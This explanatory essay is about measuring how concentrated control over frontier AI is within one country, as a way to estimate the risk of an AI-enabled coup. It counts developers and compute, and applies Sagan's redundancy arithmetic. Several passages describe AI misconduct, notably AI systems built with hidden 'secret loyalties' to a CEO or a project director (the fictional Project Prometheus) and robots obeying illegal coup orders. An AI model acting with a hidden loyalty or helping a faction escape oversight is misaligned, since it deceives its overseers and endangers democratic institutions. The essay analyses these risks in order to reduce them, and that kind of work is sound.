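# Measuring how concentrated control over AI capability is inside one country

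## What is being measured and why

A small number of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and within each of them a few people decide what the systems do and who may use them. Some researchers now ask whether a group inside a country could use those systems to take control of the country. Measuring that danger means estimating how many separate people or bodies the group would need on its side before it could use the country's AI against everyone else. If the group needs only one, a single bribe, threat or appointment might be enough, but if it needs twenty, any of them may refuse or warn the others.

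A *faction* here is a group acting together to take or keep power outside the rules. Its members may be a president's circle, military officers, the leaders of a company or some mixture. *Capture* happens when a faction becomes able to direct an AI system, or the computing power that runs it, for its own ends. This can happen through ownership, coercion, bribery, appointments or secret changes to the system. The measurer counts *independent hands*, meaning actors who can direct or withhold AI capability and whom no other actor on the list can command or replace. A chief executive and a deputy whom the chief executive can dismiss therefore count as one hand, even if the deputy runs the computers day to day.

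The essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Counting the independent actors who control AI capability gives a rough estimate of how much resistance there could be.

### The people a coup has needed

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, treats this dependence as a check on power that works even where the law does not.

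The check works differently in the two kinds of coup that Tom Davidson describes in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview about the report. In a military coup, officers order units to seize important buildings and announce that they have won. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the limits on their power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela. He considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups and noticeably less safe from executive ones.

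Neither kind requires a majority. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a problem of expectations. Few soldiers want to fight soldiers from their own country, so most wait to see who will win and join that side. A tenth of the army might succeed if it takes the radio station, silences the senior commanders and makes its victory look settled, even if the rest preferred the old government. The plotters still need the rest of society afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one after discontent spread through the population.

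Officials can also slow a leader down by refusing orders. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson and colleagues cite the episode as an example of officials declining an instruction they thought unethical. But the next official in line carried out the order. Nixon could replace the men who refused, so neither was an independent hand in the strict sense, although their departure did him great political damage.

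### How AI could lower the number

Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation a leader now needs. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the size of such a workforce. They use an outside forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to about 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. In practice that would deliver around 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Dividing the company's total by these estimates gives between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. The calculation assumes that AI will use each operation as efficiently as a brain does, and the range is too wide to support many conclusions. Still, the low end would give one company a workforce about the size of a large country's armed forces.

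The report identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. The first is *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group. Its main concern here is armies. In one scenario, a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of the robots would be enough for a faction attempting a coup if the other 90 per cent do nothing during the constitutional crisis. This applies Singh's argument about soldiers to robots.

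An AI system has a *secret loyalty* when it appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think a company's leaders are the likeliest source. A chief executive whose researchers had mostly been replaced by obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. The company could eventually sell a compromised system to the army. Experimenters have already trained models that hide their aims. As of April 2025, however, Davidson and colleagues judged this sort of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought producing it would take so much technical work that co-workers would probably notice. Secret loyalty is the hardest of the three to measure because it leaves the organisation chart unchanged. A defence ministry would still appear to control its own AI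 even if somebody at its supplier could direct it.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else, for example in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This route does not require the army or the civil service to have adopted AI. Access could narrow if the number of leading projects falls, whether because training costs keep rising, the first project to automate its own research pulls far ahead, or a government merges the projects into one. (Whether a country should want a single project is disputed, and some would avoid it unless other risks demand it.) Access could also narrow inside each project. Executives may keep dangerous capabilities from most staff on security grounds, and researchers who need the best models for their work today may lose that access once AI does the research.

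The evidence on the number of projects is mixed. In a dataset of the models that cost most to train, the report found four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after 2020. Cheaper methods and stolen models could spread capability further. The report considers these reasons weaker than the ones pointing to concentration, but that is a judgement about the future, and a measurer would do better to recount the projects each year than to assume a direction.

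The three developments also reinforce each other. Systems that openly obey a company's leaders are the obvious tool for creating secretly loyal ones. A head of state with exclusive access to a very capable adviser could ask it which military systems would cooperate with a coup.

Davidson and colleagues name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as people who might attempt this. They make no claim about how many such people would want to seize power, and they think the most plausible culprit would start with a much more modest aim. A measure of concentration is similarly limited, because it measures opportunity rather than intentions.

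Counting the independent parties that control AI shows who would be in a position to misuse it, but not when it will be good enough to stand in for soldiers or officials. That question needs separate evidence. All three developments in the report depend on AI far more capable than the systems that existed in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments or armies putting such AI to use.

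### Owning chips, using them and directing a model

*Compute* is the computing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Since there are many kinds of chip, analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent* (H100e). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, describes the method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for an H100, which is 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These speeds come from specification sheets, so two fleets with the same H100e can do different amounts of useful work.

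A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains models at or near the best capability available at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, all in the United States: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch believes these five had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but says it also chose them because it knows the American industry best. In principle, its definition also includes developers that have less compute but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories.

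Two of the five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent the chips they depend on. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), virtually all of their compute belongs to cloud companies, which rent out computers. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026, so it now rents from the parent companies of two of its rivals.

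A list of compute owners differs considerably from a list of frontier developers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of these, only Google and Meta also have a laboratory among the five frontier developers. Even Google owns more compute than its laboratory can use, because it rents many of its chips to other firms and uses others for its own products, leaving the rest for Google DeepMind.

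A company that owns the machines can withhold them by switching them off or declining to renew a contract, as far as the contract and the courts allow. The company that uses the chips decides how to divide them between research and serving customers. *Direction* is a separate power, the ability to decide how a model behaves, what it refuses and who gets the version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI can direct its models without owning the machines they run on. A faction that took over one of its suppliers could seriously harm OpenAI by cutting it off, but to make the model serve its own ends, it would have to get into the training process or tamper with the stored model.

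Some cases fall in between. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, using compute that Epoch AI estimates at up to roughly a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. A developer may have no operational control over such compute and so be unable to move it to research, and Epoch leaves open whether it should count as the developer's. For a study of capture, the answer depends on what the faction wants to do. Controlling OpenAI would not let it train a new model on those machines. But Microsoft may be the better target if the faction wants to interrupt a service that a ministry relies on.

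### Firms, agencies and individuals

The count also depends on whether it covers firms, government agencies or individuals. Suppose a country has four frontier developers, one investor controls two of them, and a security agency has the legal power to take over the systems of all four. The count could then be four firms, three individuals with the final say over a developer, or one agency. If one of the firms has a board that can overrule its chief executive and that the chief executive cannot dismiss, the number of independent individuals rises. A count of individuals can therefore be higher or lower than a count of firms.

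Legal authority can also be a misleading measure of control. Davidson and colleagues tell a fictional story in which the US government gathers its AI work into "Project Prometheus" under a single director, Dr Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and these systems build a secret loyalty to him into everything the project later supplies to the armed forces. The president and the military commanders have the legal authority to stop him, but by the end of the story they cannot, and only Reeves has control.

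Firms and governments often both have some control over the same system. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper about countries that buy frontier AI from abroad, points out that their continued access depends on both the commercial decisions of foreign companies and the regulatory decisions of foreign governments. A list of firms alone would miss the governments' control.

The choice of unit can matter more than improving the data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, uses a standard concentration index that runs from near 0 to 10,000, the value for a single holder. Across the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, the index is about 490, which is very low. Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of those models and American ones 41 per cent, so grouping the same releases by country gives an index of a little over 4,000. The number of releases is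 also a poor measure of control, because a minor model counts as much as a major one.

Nobody has validated an index of how easily a faction could capture a country's AI, and there is no series of past AI-enabled coups to test one against. The nearest proposals have a wider purpose. For example, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite indicator of power across the AI industry, after finding that earlier work had paid little attention to measurement. The available tools come from other fields. Competition authorities use concentration indices to judge mergers, and political scientists count *veto players*, the actors whose agreement a change requires, to explain why some governments find it hard to change policy. Anyone who borrows these tools for a different purpose must first state exactly which event they want to anticipate.

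## Deciding what counts as capture

Suppose a country has five frontier developers and a faction has a 5 per cent chance of capturing any given one of them. The faction's chance of success could be more than one in five if it needs only one developer, or about one in three million if it needs all five. Anyone measuring concentration therefore has to start by stating a *capture rule*, the condition under which the faction succeeds. The same rule determines whether a sixth developer would make the country safer.

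### Three rules and their arithmetic

Let *n* be the number of developers and *p* the chance of capturing each one. We also assume that capturing one developer doesn't change the chance of capturing the next, although this could be false if they all share a supplier.

If capturing any one developer is enough, the faction fails only when all of them hold out. Each holds out with probability 1 − p, so the faction succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For five developers and a p of 5 per cent, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 22.6 per cent.

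If the faction needs at least *k* of the *n* developers, the measurer adds up the chances of capturing exactly *k*, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to *n*. The chance of capturing exactly *i* of them is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* developers from *n*. For three or more out of five, the total is about 0.12 per cent.

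If the faction needs every developer, its chance is p<sup>n</sup>. With five developers that comes to 0.00003 per cent.

| Developers | Any one is enough | The faction needs a majority | The faction needs all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.73% | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |

Adding developers raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the other two. Anyone who builds an index that treats more developers as safer is therefore assuming that control of one developer is not enough to count as capture.

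In practice, some developers will be easier to capture than others. If a faction needs only one, the weakest matters most. If four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of being captured and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is captured is about 23 per cent, nearly all of it from the fifth. If the faction needs all of them, its chance of success can never exceed its chance of capturing the best-defended developer.

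The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and a real figure would have to specify a period. Suppose it is the risk per year and the faction keeps whatever it captures. After ten years, the faction has about a 40 per cent chance of holding any given developer, a 32 per cent chance of holding at least three of the five, and about a 1 per cent chance of holding all five. Executive coups can work this way, with captures accumulating over time. The faction's need for several developers protects a country much less if nobody notices and reverses the first capture.

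### Matching the rule to the danger

When an action requires approval from several parties, the faction needs all of them. Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, while some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make that decision. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI, where the head of one company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

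A country could require more than one consent for AI too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of much more capable systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) If the developer and the approving body each had an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, the chance of capturing both would be 0.25 per cent. But a consent requirement restricts only the action it covers, so a rule about training new models would not stop a chief executive from misusing one that the company had already trained.

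The faction needs to capture several developers, but perhaps not all, when rival companies have comparable systems and are willing to use them against it. Those rivals could find the faction's intrusions into government networks or help the armed forces defend themselves, so the faction has to capture enough developers to overpower the rest. That number depends on what the others do, so a simple majority can be the wrong threshold.

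The threshold can be as low as 10 per cent, Davidson's figure for a robot army. If the army buys equal numbers of robots from five suppliers, each provides 20 per cent, so one compromised supplier is enough and the risk is 22.6 per cent. With twenty suppliers, the faction would need two but have more to choose from, and the risk would rise slightly to 26 per cent. With a hundred suppliers, it would need ten, and the risk would fall to about 3 per cent. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second recommendation matters more here, because even with a handful of providers, each may supply enough for a coup on its own.

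### How far ahead the leader is

One developer might also be enough because its AI is far better than everyone else's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. If only the leader's system is powerful enough for this, the risk is the chance that the leader is captured, however many weaker rivals it has. The formula for "any one is enough" applies only to developers whose systems would each be powerful enough.

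To decide whether a lead is large enough, the measurer has to compare how long the faction needs to turn control of the AI into control of the country with how long rivals need to build something comparable. If the faction can finish in three months and the nearest rival is six months behind, capturing the leader is enough. If the faction needs a year, it will have to deal with the rival as well.

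How much a lead of a given number of months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A developer four months ahead at that point could have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. The estimate is a forecast about a situation nobody had observed when they wrote, but it is a good reason not to assume that a short lead is harmless.

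Public releases can also hide the size of a lead, since companies use new models internally before selling them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A comparison of only released models may be several months out of date.

A leader might extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. But first place has changed hands on at least one test. Davidson and colleagues note that, by April 2025, three developers had topped the results on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

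Governments could try to keep the gap between the leading developer and its competitors small. Forethought proposes making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell competitors the *weights* (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as its best one. Forethought thinks such policies, implemented well, could make a decisive lead very unlikely, though the leader would still be extremely powerful. If the policies worked, a faction that might otherwise have needed to overcome only the leader would have to overcome several developers.

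### One national project or several

Some American officials and advisers want a much larger government role in AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts.

Such a programme might merge the existing developers into one project. Whether that would reduce the risk of capture depends on how many of the five developers the faction would have needed to control. If any one would have been enough, the merger helps as long as the new project's own risk stays below 22.6 per cent, about four and a half times what each developer faced before. If the faction would have needed three, the project's risk has to be below 0.12 per cent. That means cutting the original 5 per cent by a factor of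 43, which better security might achieve. If it would have needed all five, the risk has to fall by a factor of 160,000, which is hard to imagine.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a single project to concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing inside it. It would not have to sell its best systems to keep customers, so everyone else might be left with much weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the government, partly because the president would be dealing with one project instead of several. Davidson and colleagues add that ministries and armed forces would come to depend on one supplier, and that outsiders might lack the skill to check its systems for secret loyalties.

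The main argument for merging is security. With fewer organisations to protect, the government could spend more on each, and thieves would have fewer targets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares private companies, a national project and a project led by the United States with its allies. It rates the companies as least secure and the national project as potentially the most secure, because a national project could impose strict rules on staff, buildings and computer systems. But it warns that a government could use a national project to undermine democracy.

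Forethought is less sure about the security advantage. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more effort. It might also have so many staff and buildings that it would be harder to protect than several smaller projects. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

Background checks and guarded buildings can stop a spy from stealing a model, but even very good security does little against the person who runs the project. In the story of Project Prometheus, Dr Reeves did not have to break in. Anyone measuring concentration should therefore estimate the risk from outsiders and the risk from leaders separately, since a merger could lower the first while raising the second.

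Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be harmful overall because it concentrates power, but it considers the question very uncertain. It would change its conclusion if the danger of AI escaping human control outweighed the danger of a coup, or if somebody designed a central project with reliable limits on its power. It also expects the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. Similarly, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a government project and warns that a careless one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. It also notes that a project could in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models by monopolising the necessary compute, leaving no rival to catch up.

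In January 2026, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined whether governments should develop AGI together. Forethought mostly does not plan to continue this work. If partner governments had to approve the project's important decisions, a faction in one country would also need consent from abroad. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs. A few days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarified that he meant the state should expropriate the companies, not rescue them.

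Ackerman and Forethought differ partly over which faction is most likely to seize control. If it is the companies' owners, nationalisation takes the AI away from them, but if it is the circle around a head of state, nationalisation could give that circle all five developers at once.

Some arguments for fewer projects are about accidents rather than capture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares a race between several powers to Russian roulette, because each might build a system it cannot control. A single such failure could be catastrophic, so every additional project adds risk. A merger could make such an accident less likely but capture more likely, and an index that added the two risks together would hide this tradeoff.

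### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire, because each additional guard could help fight off terrorists but might also secretly be working for them. An additional AI developer creates the same problem. It can resist a faction that has captured its rivals, but a faction can also capture it and use its systems against the other developers.

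Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan, who explains the trade-off with aircraft engines. A second engine can keep the aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also explode and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are catastrophic in this way.

If each engine fails with probability p, and a share c of failures is catastrophic, the chance of losing an aircraft with n engines is 1 − (1 − cp)<sup>n</sup> + ((1 − c)p)<sup>n</sup>. The first part, 1 − (1 − cp)<sup>n</sup>, is the chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and the last term is the chance that every engine stops without one. With Sagan's figure of 40 per cent for c and a p of 5 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent for one engine, 4.05 for two, 5.9 for three and 7.8 for four, so two engines are the safest choice. Boeing used an analysis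 of this kind, with real reliability figures, when it chose two engines for the 777.

For developers, c is the share of captures that would be enough on their own. If c is 1, the formula becomes the one for "any one is enough", and if c is 0, it becomes the one for "the faction needs all". In between, five developers, each with a 5 per cent chance of capture, are safer than one only if c is below about a fifth, and two are safer than one only if c is below a half. Estimating c is more practical than deciding which pure rule is correct, although it still takes judgement.

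Sagan's second concern is *shirking*, when people make less effort because they expect someone else to act. A developer that notices something suspicious in a rival's model might assume that another company or an agency will report it. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn (2004) replied that the size of this effect matters a great deal and that nobody had measured it. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Five guards together are then about 56 per cent effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, which makes five guards together about 92 per cent effective.

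Bunn also points out that members of larger groups can supervise each other. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would seriously weaken the defence, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task. For AI, this suggests that extra developers help most when they can inspect or block one another. If five developers each had separate, unsupervised access to a defence ministry's computers, an attacker would have five possible ways in.

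Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's argument on a computer in *How a System Backfires* and found that traitors among the guards could reduce security as the force grew. Shirking made the problem worse. Sagan's third concern was that people take more risks when they feel protected, but this risk-taking did not reduce security by itself. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number rose, so each new recruit made infiltration easier throughout the force. A government with one small team of AI inspectors could have the same difficulty. Adding developers would then increase p as well as n, and the simple formulas would understate the risk.

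Moving dangerous material between sites creates more opportunities for attackers. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post by Geoff Forden, applies Sagan's argument to a hypothetical second, secret Pakistani nuclear arsenal. Bases would need a procedure for admitting unfamiliar teams carrying weapons, and extremists could pose as one of those teams. Forethought's proposal to make the leading developer sell model weights to its competitors carries a similar risk. The sales would shorten the developer's lead but also create more copies to steal and more deliveries to intercept.

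There is little evidence on how large these effects are. At a 2017 event recorded by Stanford University's international security centre (CISAC, 2017), Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had been fairly theoretical and had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Guards can therefore be a serious threat, but we can't tell whether hiring more of them increased thefts without knowing how many each site employed.

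## Counting who can train or run a frontier system

The calculations so far have taken the number of developers as known, but that number depends on four choices: the date, whether an actor must be able to train a new model or only run an existing one, the threshold for calling a system "frontier", and the rule for deciding which actors belong to the country. For the United States in mid-2025, changing only the threshold moves the count of trainers between one and seven.

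A country's list should include actors whose leaders or machines are in the country, because a faction can threaten or replace people within its reach and seize machines on its territory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so it belongs on both countries' lists, with a note on what each government could seize. Laws often cover more developers than this. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. That scope makes sense for a safety rule but is too broad for this count, because it would include a laboratory in Beijing with users in Chicago, whose director an American president could not arrest.

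### Training compute as the threshold

The most common threshold is based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, used to train a model. This number is a rough guide to capability, and outsiders can estimate it. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about half the amount used to train GPT-4.

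By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, from twelve developers. Seven of the twelve are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), the chip designer Nvidia and a start-up called Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are Chinese, Mistral is French, and the oil company Aramco is Saudi.

Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP leaves only xAI clearly above it, with Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also pass, but Epoch calls that estimate speculative and puts the likely range between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The list has no estimate above the threshold for OpenAI or Google, though it also has no estimates for several of their newest models. This count describes the 2025 frontier poorly because it leaves out both companies.

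The count could instead include every developer whose largest model used at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest known model, Grok-3. That threshold is 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI meet it. Epoch's chip estimates cover the same five developers, so two quite different methods agree, although Google and Meta barely meet the threshold. Google qualifies with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Meta with Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which it never released.

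Those margins are small compared with the errors in the estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below it. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes fall below 10<sup>25</sup> but cannot rule out being above it. A careful count would therefore give one figure for the developers that clearly pass and another that includes the doubtful cases.

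A count based on training compute can also miss a developer that builds capable models with less compute. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the widely used R1 model, is not among the 33.

### Why a fixed line inflates the count

By 2017 two models had used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. This roughly sixtyfold increase overstates growth at the frontier, because smaller developers were reaching 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after the leaders had far exceeded it.

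Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.6 a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 1.5 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6). A model that sets the record today would have a tenth of the record compute in eighteen months and a hundredth in three years. A law that sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations will therefore cover more and more models that are far from the best.

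Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of large AI models by projecting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. Their median forecast for models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. Subtracting each year-end total from the next gives about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number within a factor of ten of the largest model stays at 14 to 16 a year. When Kumar and Manning ran their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell inside its range, but they had fitted it to data from the same years, so this is weaker support than a test on other years would give.

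A threshold that moves with the largest model can still produce very different counts. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest. Its conservative scenario, in which only one or two developers keep up with the spending, has 3, and its aggressive scenario has 56. The count should reflect these differences because they are real changes in concentration. Epoch also defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they were released. This definition is useful for tracking trends but not for counting rivals, because a top five always has five models.

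All these forecasts count models, and one developer may train several. OpenAI alone accounts for 8 of Epoch's 33. Kumar and Manning offer a way to cap the number of developers. If the largest training run uses a share *s* of all the compute used to train released models that year, at most 1/*s* developers could have carried out a run of that size. The limit was two in 2020, when GPT-3 used 46 per cent of the total, six in 2022, when Google's Minerva used 15 per cent, and ten in 2024, when the largest run used about 10 per cent. The true number can be much lower if developers use the remaining compute for smaller models.

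Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. By Epoch's mid-2025 figures, only xAI of the three was still within a tenth of the largest training run.

### Chips in hand and months behind

Estimating who could train the next frontier model requires looking at chips, because a list of past models only shows who has already trained one. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Assuming it achieves 40 per cent of that, though real figures vary, it completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a hundred days. Training a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model in that time therefore takes roughly 29,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers by compute, had the equivalent of about 635,000 H100s at the end of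 2025.

A start-up could also train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Reflection AI has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100 equivalents. At the same rate, Reflection would get about 46,000, enough to pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in around two months. A fixed threshold would then count Reflection and SpaceXAI equally.

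A threshold relative to the largest user can also be applied to chips. At the end of 2025, the largest user was OpenAI, with the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s. If a developer must have at least half that much compute, the threshold is about 870,000. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta also meet it, but SpaceXAI does not. Meta has just under a million, but Epoch's range for it runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million. The best count is therefore four developers, though the uncertainty about Meta alone could reduce it to three.

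The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) adds a test of intent by counting only companies that have enough compute for frontier training and are trying to build AGI. It finds five worldwide, the same five as above. It puts the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $35–45 billion in 2026, and lists only Google and OpenAI as certain to have one in 2026. The 2026 system has 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, or about a million H100e. The forecast was too pessimistic about at least one rival, since Epoch estimates that SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100e available by the middle of that year, even after its parent had rented a whole data centre to Anthropic.

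A company's lack of intent to compete at the frontier is a weak reason to leave it off the list, because it can change its mind quickly. Building capacity is much slower. By the post's estimate, a new site takes at least nine months to build and another two or three to fill with chips. Companies that have the chips but don't intend to compete therefore belong on a reserve list.

The measures above capture how good each actor's AI is only indirectly. To measure it directly, one can take a test score and count the months between the leader first reaching it and a rival doing so. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points because it can be compared directly with the time a faction needs to take control. A three-point gap means little near the top of a test that almost everyone passes. The compute rule is much looser than a cutoff of a few months, since a tenfold difference in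 compute corresponds to a lag of about eighteen months.

### Who the law counts

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, classifies AI developers by compute and revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A frontier developer is *large*, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares three states' laws and shows that New York's law and the one Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 use the same two thresholds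 as California's.

Akerman, a law firm, estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which implies fewer than a dozen developers. Neither firm gives a full list.

Anyone measuring capture should be wary of the revenue test, because a start-up can raise enough from investors to train a frontier model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Under California's wording, a company also stays on the list for a model it trained years ago, whether or not it could train another. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a defence laboratory that trained its own model would not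 be counted.

The laws may still produce better data. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file disclosures in Illinois, and the state must publish the names of those that file. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions to keep up with the frontier. If the legislature follows its advice, the threshold, now fixed, will change as the frontier advances.

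### Running a model someone else trained

Many organisations that could never train a model like Llama 3.1 405B can run one. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100 chips, but one server with eight can hold all of it. Its 405 billion weights fill about 405 gigabytes at one byte each, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

An actor counts as able to run a frontier system if it has a copy of the weights and enough chips, and nobody else can switch the model off. A ministry that uses a model over the internet is only a customer. If it keeps a copy on its own servers, it counts as able to run the model, but it isn't independent if the president can dismiss the minister.

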